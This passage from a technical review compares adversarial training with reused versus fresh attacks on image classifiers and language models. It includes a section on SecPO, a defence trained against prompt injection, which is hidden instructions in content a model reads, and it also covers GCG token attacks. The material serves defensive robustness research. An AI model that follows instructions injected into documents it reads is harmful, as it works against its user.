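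The growing pool thus handles stale attacks by selection. It replays old attacks unchanged, as MemLoss does with images, whereas R2D2 improves them before training on them. An attack that no longer fools the model has a low loss, so it ranks low and is rarely selected again. Selection takes little computation, but it can't improve an old attack that a few more steps would have made effective.

Howe and colleagues used this training to compare models of very different sizes, the largest with over 11 billion parameters. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation. At every size tested, attackers gained more from doubling their computation than defenders gained from doubling theirs, though the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. Almost all the computation in this kind of training goes to searching for adversarial examples.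 In He and colleagues' runs, model updates took less than 3% of the total computation, whereas they would take 9% of the passes in PGD-10 training on images.

### Persistent token attacks against fresh embedding attacks

Token search takes so much computation that a persistent token attack can still need far more than a fresh attack on the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues compared R2D2 with their method CAT, which runs a fresh ten-step attack on the embeddings of each example. By their count of forward and backward passes, R2D2 took about 128.5 times as much computation as CAT per example and 299 times as much over the whole training run.

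The first figure matches a count of model runs. If each GCG step tests 512 candidates, its usual setting, and adds one forward and one backward run for the gradient, five steps take 5 × 514 = 2,570 runs. Ten embedding steps take 20 runs, so the ratio is exactly 128.5. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a full GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of runs, so persistence had already cut the search per example by a factor of around 100.

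In July 2026, He and colleagues compared a growing pool, which they also call R2D2, with CAT and latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT runs a fresh eight-step attack on the vectors inside the network. Each cell gives the computation per training step, in trillions of operations, and the share of correctly classified IMDB reviews that GCG then caused the model to misclassify.

| Model | Growing pool | Latent attacks (LAT) | Embedding attacks (CAT) |
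|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750 / 58% | 167 / 2% | 185 / 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 331 / 35% | 66 / 10% | 76 / 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 162 / 19% | 29 / 14% | 32 / 19% |

Using the pool took 4 to 22 times as much computation as using fresh attacks and never made a model more robust than fresh attacks did. The computation for Llama looks odd because it is 11 times Qwen's, although Llama is only 2.4 times as large and went through fewer rounds. The ratios of about 4 to 6 for the two smaller models are probably more typical of this setup. They are also far below 299, partly because He and colleagues' GCG tested 128 candidates per step.

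The pool did better on two other tasks. GCG succeeded against 11% of spam-detection texts with the pool and 29% with LAT. On PasswordMatch, which asks whether two short strings are the same, GCG succeeded against 4% with the pool, 88% with LAT and 92% with no defence. PasswordMatch inputs have 12 to 20 tokens, and the attack adds ten more. He and colleagues conclude that training on perturbed vectors transfers poorly to token attacks that are nearly as long as the input.

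This advantage may be partly an artefact. As He and colleagues describe it, the pool's training attacks and the final test both use the same set of at most 100 texts. If the code does this too, the pool method trained on attacked versions of its own test texts. Its clean accuracy on IMDB supports this, since it reached 100% with two of the three models, which had scored 97% and 94% on validation data before adversarial training. Such overlap would inflate the pool method's results on every dataset, so its poor result on IMDB is more reliable than its win on PasswordMatch.

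### One model's attacks, another model's training data

Attacks found against one model can also be used to train another. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model reads for its user. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on about 19,000 examples, and for each example they ran a new search of 240 attempts against the current model. Each example appeared only once, so there were no earlier attacks on it to reuse. But they saved the attacks and trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on them without any further search.

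The first run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. The second took 7 hours on eight, about a fifth of the GPU time, for a model more than three times the size. The table gives the success rates of Genetic, TAP and PISmith, three attacks not used in training. The standard loss, used by the earlier defence Meta-SecAlign, keeps the model close to its undefended version even on attacked inputs. Chen and colleagues' new loss removes that constraint.

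| Training attacks and loss | Llama-3.1-8B (fresh search) | Qwen3.6-27B (saved attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed attacks, standard loss | 89.1 / 84.6 / 95.1% | 93.7 / 90.1 / 94.0% |
| Searched attacks, standard loss | 29.2 / 31.9 / 23.5% | 60.9 / 46.5 / 6.5% |
| Searched attacks, new loss | 12.3 / 12.2 / 7.0% | 13.3 / 12.5 / 1.8% |

With the standard loss, training on saved attacks helped Qwen less than training on fresh attacks helped Llama against two of the three test attacks, but more against PISmith. With the new loss, the two models were about equally robust to Genetic and TAP. The models differ in size and quality, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reuse. Chen and colleagues did not train Qwen on fresh attacks generated against it, which would have isolated that effect.

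The saved attacks probably transfer well because they are readable instructions written by another language model. Such text exploits many models' tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. In another test, Chen and colleagues substituted the saved attacks into a different training method for Qwen, and the success rate of the Genetic attack fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

### Persistent adversaries for taking a model apart

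*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses a persistent attack for a different purpose, to check an explanation of how a network works. Its method splits the weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 simple pieces and trains a second network to predict, for each input, how important each piece is. If the predictions are right, removing any combination of the unimportant pieces should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. An adversary looks for the combination that changes it most. For a piece with predicted importance g, the share of the piece that stays in place is

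$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

and the adversary chooses r. A piece with g = 1 always stays, while the adversary can remove a piece with g = 0 completely.

The values of r persist from batch to batch, but each belongs to a place in the batch rather than to a particular text, so it carries over to unrelated text in the next batch, as in "free" training and FGSM-BP. There is one value for each piece at each of 512 token positions in each of 64 texts, or about 1.3 billion in all. Of the three updates to r per batch, two need their own gradient passes. The third, as in "free" training, uses the gradient from the backward pass that updates the weights.

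The final losses bear on the researchers' worry that training might trap the persistent adversary. At the end of training, the loss was 0.57 under the persistent adversary and 0.93 under the fresh adversary used for evaluation. The researchers regard the second loss as the most important measure of a run. A trapped adversary would produce this gap, but the gap could also arise because the adversary acts on only a random subset of the 24 weight matrices at each training step. The evaluation adversary, however, must use the same r for a given piece on every text in the batch, which should make it weaker.

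Longer fresh attacks raised the loss much more. On one evaluation batch, it was 0.83 after 20 attack steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. The researchers argue that a good explanation needn't survive the strongest possible attack, because many pieces that are unimportant for an input still add a little noise to the output. A long enough attack can keep the noise that pushes the output one way and remove the rest. They therefore restrict the evaluation adversary to one set of values per batch, so it has to find faults that recur across many texts.

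## Robustness and cost compared with fresh multi-step attacks

For language models, fresh attacks on the embeddings often did as well as stored token attacks with far less computation. Image classifiers allow a closer comparison because the stored and fresh attacks can use the same kind of gradient step. The table lists, in date order, five studies that trained models on CIFAR-10 with each kind of attack. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except in the earliest study, which used 0.031. Epoch counts are for the reuse method.

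| Study | Network | Epochs | Test attack | Reuse | Fresh PGD | Minutes, reuse / fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-34-10 | 40 | PGD-20 | ATTA-1: 50.96% | 47.07% | 134 / 2,027 |
| Same, TRADES loss | WRN-34-10 | 40 | PGD-20 | ATTA-1: 54.50% | 56.60% | 199 / 2,028 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-18 | 30 | AutoAttack | ATTA: 42.51%, ATAS: 45.38% | 45.97% | 18 / 74 |
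| Same | WRN-28-10 | 30 | AutoAttack | ATTA: 46.84%, ATAS: 48.72% | 51.27% | 102 (ATTA), 98 (ATAS) / 509 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-18 | 110 | AutoAttack | FGSM-MEP: 49.00% | 48.68% | 73 / 265 |
| Pan and Yao, 2026 | ResNet-18 | 100 | AutoAttack | FGSM-PGI: 49.89% | 50.49% | 44 / 117 |
| Teymourian and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18 | 30 | AutoAttack | ATAS: 38.06% | 46.46% | plotted only |

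In 2020, one-step reuse seemed to beat PGD-10 by almost four points in robustness with a fifteenth of the training time. In the later studies, it was usually less robust than PGD-10 and at best 0.3 points ahead, and it cut training time by a factor of 2.7 to 5.2. Much of the difference between the 2020 and later results comes from how the 2020 baseline was trained.

### Where the fifteenfold saving came from

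ATTA-1 takes two gradient passes per batch and PGD-10 takes 11, so reuse can explain a factor of at most 5.5. Zheng and colleagues measured a factor of 15.1. (Their headline figure of 14.1 is this ratio minus one.) They also ran ATTA with the same numbers of attack steps as fresh PGD, which makes it possible to separate the causes:

| Attack steps per batch | Fresh PGD (min) | ATTA (min) | Ratio |
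|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 134 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 600 | 196 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 785 | 267 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2,027 | 690 | 2.9 |

In each row, both methods run the same number of passes per batch, yet ATTA finishes in about a third of the time. Storing perturbations can't be the reason, since loading and saving them only adds work. The 15.1-fold speedup therefore splits into a factor of 2.9 unrelated to reuse and a factor of 5.1 from cutting ten attack steps to one. The second factor is close to the 5.5 expected from the number of passes.

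The first factor is probably the length of training. ATTA trained for 40 epochs. Zheng and colleagues ran the fresh baseline with the code and recommended settings of Mądry's group and do not state the number of epochs, but their timings allow two estimates. Each extra attack step added about 62 minutes to ATTA's 40 epochs, or 1.55 minutes per epoch. Each attack step in the fresh PGD-10 run took 181 minutes, which suggests about 117 epochs. Apart from the attack step, ATTA-1 took about 1.8 minutes per epoch, and the weight updates in the fresh run took 214 minutes, which suggests about 119 epochs. Both estimates assume that the two programs ran a pass at the same speed, but their agreement is encouraging.

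If the estimates are right, a 40-epoch run of fresh PGD-10 would have taken about 690 minutes, and ATTA-1 would have been about five times as fast. A shorter schedule saves time, but fresh attacks can use one too.

On MNIST, a shorter schedule doesn't seem to have saved ATTA any time. ATTA-40 took 4,650 seconds to train, slightly longer than the 3,933 seconds for fresh PGD-40. ATTA-1 took 297 seconds, about 13 times faster than fresh PGD-40, because it used fewer steps. Based on the number of passes, it should have been 20 times faster, but the network is so small that the other work in each batch takes up a larger share of the time.

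Accumulation is also clearest in the MNIST results. Training on a fresh one-step attack gave 15.82% accuracy under PGD-40 and a fresh ten-step attack gave 34.92%, while ATTA-1 gave 96.31%. However, the comparison disadvantages short fresh attacks. With the 0.01 step that Zheng and colleagues list for MNIST, ten steps move a pixel by at most 0.1, a third of the budget, and a longer step would have made the fresh attacks much stronger. With the TRADES loss, ATTA-1 was slightly less accurate than fresh PGD-40 (96.10% against 96.54%) and took 460 seconds instead of 6,544.

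### Robust overfitting and the 2020 baseline

Longer training can also make an adversarially trained model worse. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images, typically after the learning rate drops. Catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on the training images too. Jia and colleagues recorded a typical case of robust overfitting with fresh PGD training on Tiny ImageNet. Between the best checkpoint and the last, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 16.00% to 12.84%, while clean accuracy rose from 43.6% to 45.3%. The usual remedies are early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out images, or averaging the weights over training.

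Zheng and colleagues' fresh PGD-10 model also combines high clean accuracy (87.49%) with low robust accuracy (47.07% under PGD-20). Huang and colleagues later trained a slightly shallower network, WRN-28-10, with fresh PGD-10. Its accuracy was 85.00% on clean data, 55.51% under PGD-10 and 53.53% under PGD-50. Its accuracy under PGD-20 must lie between the last two figures, at least six points above that of Zheng's model.

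ATTA's results hardly changed between the two studies. On WRN-28-10, Huang and colleagues measured 51.52% under PGD-10 and 48.94% under PGD-50, consistent with the 50.96% that Zheng and colleagues measured under PGD-20. ATTA's 2020 lead became a deficit because the fresh baseline improved. Robust overfitting is a likely reason the 2020 baseline was weak, since that run seems to have been about three times as long as ATTA's. Other training settings, such as weight decay, could also have contributed, and the paper gives no checkpoint-by-checkpoint results that would settle the question.

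The 2020 results with the TRADES loss were already more like the later results. Fresh PGD-10 reached 56.60% robust accuracy, and ATTA-1 was 2.1 points lower. ATTA-3 came within 0.3 points of fresh PGD-10 in 320 minutes instead of 2,028, and ATTA-10 exceeded it by 0.7 points in 752 minutes. The fresh run probably had a longer schedule here too, so the time savings overstate the effect of reuse.

With the ordinary loss, ATTA-1's lead also shrank under PGD-100, from 3.9 points to 1.4. ATTA-1 kept 48.18% accuracy and the fresh PGD-10 model kept 46.77%. Under PGD-20 with 20 random starts, ATTA-1 kept 48.48%, but Zheng and colleagues do not report that test for the baseline. They also report 76% for ATTA-1 under the margin-based C&W attack, which is higher than its 64.16% under single-step FGSM. A working 20-step attack should reduce accuracy more than FGSM does, so the C&W attack was probably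 badly configured.

### The same schedule for both

Huang and colleagues report training the single-step methods for 30 epochs. They don't say how many epochs they used for PGD-10, but their timings suggest the same schedule. PGD-10 took 5.6 times as long as FGSM with a random start on ResNet-18 and 5.1 times as long on WRN-28-10, close to the 5.5 expected from the number of passes if the schedules match. The comparison is therefore a much better test of reuse than the one from 2020.

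Reusing perturbations cut training time by a factor of about four on ResNet-18 and five on WRN-28-10, roughly as expected, but it also reduced robustness under AutoAttack. ATTA was 3.5 points behind fresh PGD-10 on ResNet-18 and 4.4 points behind on WRN-28-10. ATAS, which uses adaptive step sizes, narrowed those gaps to 0.6 and 2.6 points.

On ResNet-18, ATTA was no better than FGSM with a random start, which reached 42.95% robust accuracy in 13 minutes without storing perturbations. Storing them helped on the larger network, where random-start training fell to 0% and ATTA did not. On ResNet-18, ATTA also outperformed two older fast methods with similar training budgets, "free" training (36.00%) and YOPO (33.21%), which refines the perturbation mostly through the network's first layer.

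The deficit grows with the perturbation budget. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Budget | ResNet-18: PGD-10 / ATTA / ATAS | WRN-28-10: PGD-10 / ATTA / ATAS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 45.97 / 42.51 / 45.38% | 51.27 / 46.84 / 48.72% |
| 12/255 | 32.99 / 27.85 / 30.56% | 36.95 / 29.85 / 33.58% |
| 16/255 | 23.34 / 17.02 / 21.09% | 27.24 / 19.11 / 22.58% |

At 16/255, ATTA kept only 70% to 73% of the robust accuracy of fresh PGD-10, compared with 91% to 92% at 8/255. This may be partly because ATTA's step size stayed at 4/255. At 16/255, a pixel's perturbation needs four epochs to reach the bound after restarting from zero. Even if the pixel's gradient never changes sign, its perturbation averages 85% of the budget over a ten-epoch reset period, compared with 95% at 8/255. A larger step would close that gap, at the risk of collapse.

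The methods rank in the same order on CIFAR-100, with smaller differences. At 8/255 on ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 23.04% for fresh PGD-10, 22.62% for ATAS and 21.03% for ATTA. On WRN-28-10, it was 27.11%, 25.03% and 24.42%, respectively.

### Why PGD-20 flatters some methods

The choice of test attack can reverse the ranking of reuse and fresh attacks. Jia and colleagues tested the same ResNet-18 models under several attacks, here at their best checkpoints:

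| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh PGD | 52.83% | 52.60% | 51.08% | 48.68% |
| FGSM-EP | 53.62% | 53.27% | 49.86% | 47.94% |
| FGSM-MEP | 54.36% | 54.17% | 50.75% | 49.00% |

FGSM-EP's accuracy is 0.8 points higher than the fresh multi-step baseline's under PGD-20 but 0.7 points lower under AutoAttack. Increasing PGD from 20 to 50 steps barely changes any model's accuracy. Switching from PGD-50 to C&W, which uses a different loss, lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the baseline and by 3.4 points for the two reuse models.

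The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which PGD normally maximizes, suggests why the loss matters. If z_j is the model's score for class j, p_j the probability it assigns to that class, and y the correct class, then

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

PGD pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. If the model spreads its probability over several wrong classes, the image may not reach any of them. A margin attack concentrates on the strongest wrong class, and AutoAttack includes an attack that targets particular wrong classes in turn, so either can find errors that plain PGD misses.

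All three models trained on cross-entropy attacks, so the attack loss alone can't explain why the reuse models lose more. The reuse models also train with Jia's regularizer, which may make them especially resistant to movement in the direction of the single-step attack, but no one seems to have measured this effect separately.

The number of test steps matters more for ATTA, which has no regularizer. Huang and colleagues found that, at a budget of 16/255, ATTA's accuracy on WRN-28-10 fell 6.2 points, from 30.11% under PGD-10 to 23.92% under PGD-50. The model trained with fresh PGD-10 attacks lost 3.0 points. A short test attack gives a poor estimate of the robustness of a model trained with single-step attacks, since the loss surface around its images is probably more curved and an attack needs more steps to raise the loss.

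### Reuse with a regularizer

Among the studies in the first table that measured robustness to AutoAttack, only Jia and colleagues found that reusing perturbations did better than fresh PGD. Their method, FGSM-MEP, led by 0.32 points at the best checkpoint and by 0.07 at the last. It trained in 73 minutes, compared with 265 for PGD, which is 3.6 times as fast. This matches the difference in passes per batch almost exactly, since PGD makes 11 and FGSM-MEP makes three, counting the regularizer as the third.

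The baseline had no regularizer, so the comparison attributes the effect of the extra loss term to reuse. Without that term, FGSM-MEP reached 43.99%, 4.7 points below fresh PGD, in about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues found a 3.5-point deficit for ATTA on the same type of network. The two groups used different schedules but found similar deficits for plain one-step reuse. Adding a comparable smoothness term to the ten-step attack would show whether reuse can match fresh attacks when both methods have one.

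On CIFAR-100, FGSM-MEP and fresh PGD were again nearly equal under AutoAttack, at 25.67% and 25.48%. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-MEP reached 17.56% at the best checkpoint, against 16.00% for fresh PGD, and took a quarter of the time. Its accuracy fell to 15.50% by the last epoch, so robust overfitting affects reuse methods too, though the drop was smaller than for fresh PGD. Jia and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by accuracy under PGD-10 and do not describe a separate validation set. If they used the test images, the best-checkpoint scores are slightly too high for every method.

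### The FastAT benchmark

Pan and Yao's FastAT benchmark, released in April 2026, removes most of these differences between studies. They implemented over twenty fast methods in one program and trained each for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, and random crops and flips. They used a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a close variant for Tiny ImageNet. They trained every method with label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. They held out 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny ImageNet) and chose the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy on them. They averaged each result over three random seeds. They do not state the perturbation budget, but the scores are consistent with the usual 8/255.

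The paper states that weight averaging applies to every method, but its table lists fresh PGD both with and without it. The row without it shows how a weak baseline affects the comparison. The accuracies are under AutoAttack, and the time is for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Stores a perturbation per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh PGD, weight averaging | no | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
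| Fresh PGD, no averaging | no | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
| FGSM-PGI | yes | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| FGSM-PCO | yes | 48.52% | 19.97% | 11.24% | 50 |
| LIET | no | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| FGSM-UAP (one shared perturbation) | no | 49.44% | 25.84% | 18.90% | 43 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | no | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 30 |
| N-FGSM (larger random noise) | no | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |

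FGSM-PGI, the benchmark's version of Jia and colleagues' method, beats unaveraged PGD on CIFAR-10 by 5.6 points and trails averaged PGD by 0.6. Averaging the weights adds almost no training time, so the comparison with averaged PGD is the fair one. The unaveraged PGD model also shows signs of robust overfitting, with a clean accuracy of 85.35% against 82.36% for the averaged model. Choosing its checkpoint on validation images did not fix this.

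The 0.6-point deficits on the two CIFAR datasets are small but probably real, since they are more than three times the standard deviation between seeds (0.08 to 0.17 points for these methods). The 0.2-point deficit on Tiny ImageNet is about the size of the noise. Judged by PGD-20 alone, FGSM-PGI would appear 1.6 points more robust on CIFAR-10, at 55.91% against 54.28%.

FGSM-PGI took about 38% as long as fresh PGD on both CIFAR datasets and 39% as long on Tiny ImageNet. Based on the number of gradient passes alone, it should take 27% as long. Assuming that PGD uses ten steps, the CIFAR-10 times fit a model in which each gradient pass adds about 550 seconds to the whole run and everything else takes about 900 seconds. With three passes, the predicted time for FGSM-PGI is 2,550 seconds, close to the measured 2,647. The 900 seconds would cover work such as loading images and checking the validation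 set. This overhead matters less on a larger network, where each pass takes longer, so FGSM-PGI's relative time should be closer to 27% there.

The benchmark's least favorable result for reuse is that LIET does about as well as fresh PGD and slightly better than FGSM-PGI on all three datasets. LIET takes about as much time as FGSM-PGI and stores no perturbation for each image. Pan and Yao identified the methods that no other method beats in both training time and AutoAttack accuracy. By their figures, FGSM-PGI belongs to that group only on Tiny ImageNet, where it uses four times as much memory as LIET.

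Reuse also does not guarantee good results. FGSM-PCO was competitive on CIFAR-10 but fell far behind on the harder datasets. It had one of the highest clean accuracies on Tiny ImageNet (59.67%), which suggests its training attack had become too weak.

The benchmark does not include ATTA or ATAS, so it doesn't measure how accumulation affects a method that also uses weight averaging and label smoothing. FGSM-PGI relies too heavily on its regularizer to be a substitute for ATTA or ATAS.

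### ImageNet without a fresh baseline

The saving from reuse would be most valuable on ImageNet, but neither ATTA nor ATAS has a fresh multi-step baseline there. Huang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to train one. Training a ResNet-50 using FGSM with a random start took them 115 hours on two data-centre GPUs. Scaled by the number of passes, PGD-10 training would take about 630 hours, or 26 days.

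The ImageNet comparison could include only fast methods. With ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.07% for ATAS, 29.46% for ATTA and 22.40% for "free" training, while FGSM with a random start collapsed to zero. At 2/255, FGSM with a random start did not collapse, and the differences were smaller. ATAS reached 46.01%, ATTA 45.00%, FGSM with a random start 43.58% and "free" training 40.80%. On CIFAR-10, reuse had its clearest advantage over a random start on the larger network, and the same advantage seems to appear on ImageNet at the larger budget.

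Zheng and colleagues had earlier compared ATTA-2, trained for 20 epochs, with published figures for "free" training at 2/255. ATTA-2's accuracy was about one point higher under PGD-10 (44.57% against 43.52%) but only 0.1 points higher under PGD-100. Its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower. ATTA-2 took 97 hours to train on one RTX 2080 Ti, while the "free" run took about 50 hours on four P100s, an older GPU, so the times are hard to compare.

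Jia and colleagues also have no ImageNet model trained with fresh PGD attacks. Their FGSM-BP, which starts each attack from the previous batch's perturbations, kept 34.93% accuracy under PGD-50 at 4/255, compared with 33.08% for "free" training and 32.66% for FGSM with a random start. It took half as long as "free" training but 43% longer than the random start, so its gain of about two points over the random start might be smaller if both had the same training time.

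### Re-tests of ATAS

An independent re-test in 2026 found ATAS much less robust than first reported. Teymourian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ATAS and measured 38.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, where Huang and colleagues had reported 45.38%. Fresh PGD-10 training reached 46.46% in the re-test, close to the original 45.97%. ATAS trailed PGD-10 by 8.4 points in the re-test, compared with 0.6 in the original study.

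The re-tested model had a clean accuracy of 87.23%, compared with 81.22% for the original ATAS, which again suggests that its training attack was too weak. One possible cause is a failure to align stored perturbations with the randomly cropped and flipped images. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 7.6 points lower in the re-test, and Zheng and colleagues saw similar shifts in both accuracies when they left this alignment step out of ATTA-1. A different step size or reset period could also produce this pattern.

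On CIFAR-100 with a WRN-28 network, ATAS had 7.21% accuracy under AutoAttack in the re-test, against 25.03% in the original paper. On the pathology images of PathMNIST, its robust accuracy was below 1%, while training with fresh PGD-10 attacks gave about 50%. On CIFAR-10 at budgets of 12/255 and 16/255, its average accuracy under PGD-10 was 12.1% and 8.9%. The standard deviations between runs were nearly as large as these averages, so some runs had probably collapsed while others had not.

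Teymourian and colleagues gave each older method a single configuration for all datasets, arguing that a method is no longer fast if it needs several trial runs to find working settings. That standard is reasonable for a practical tool but hard for ATAS to meet. Huang and colleagues raised the constant c in ATAS's step-size formula for ImageNet, where gradients are larger, and PathMNIST might need its own value too. Teymourian and colleagues were also comparing ATAS with their own method, SORA, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

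The re-test included methods that store nothing for each image. On ResNet-18, SORA and N-FGSM both reached 44.0% under AutoAttack with two passes per batch, 2.5 points below fresh PGD-10. The 45.38% originally reported for ATAS is only 1.4 points higher than their result. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the best reported result for storing perturbations and adapting the step is a point or two better than a good random start, but the re-test puts it six points behind.
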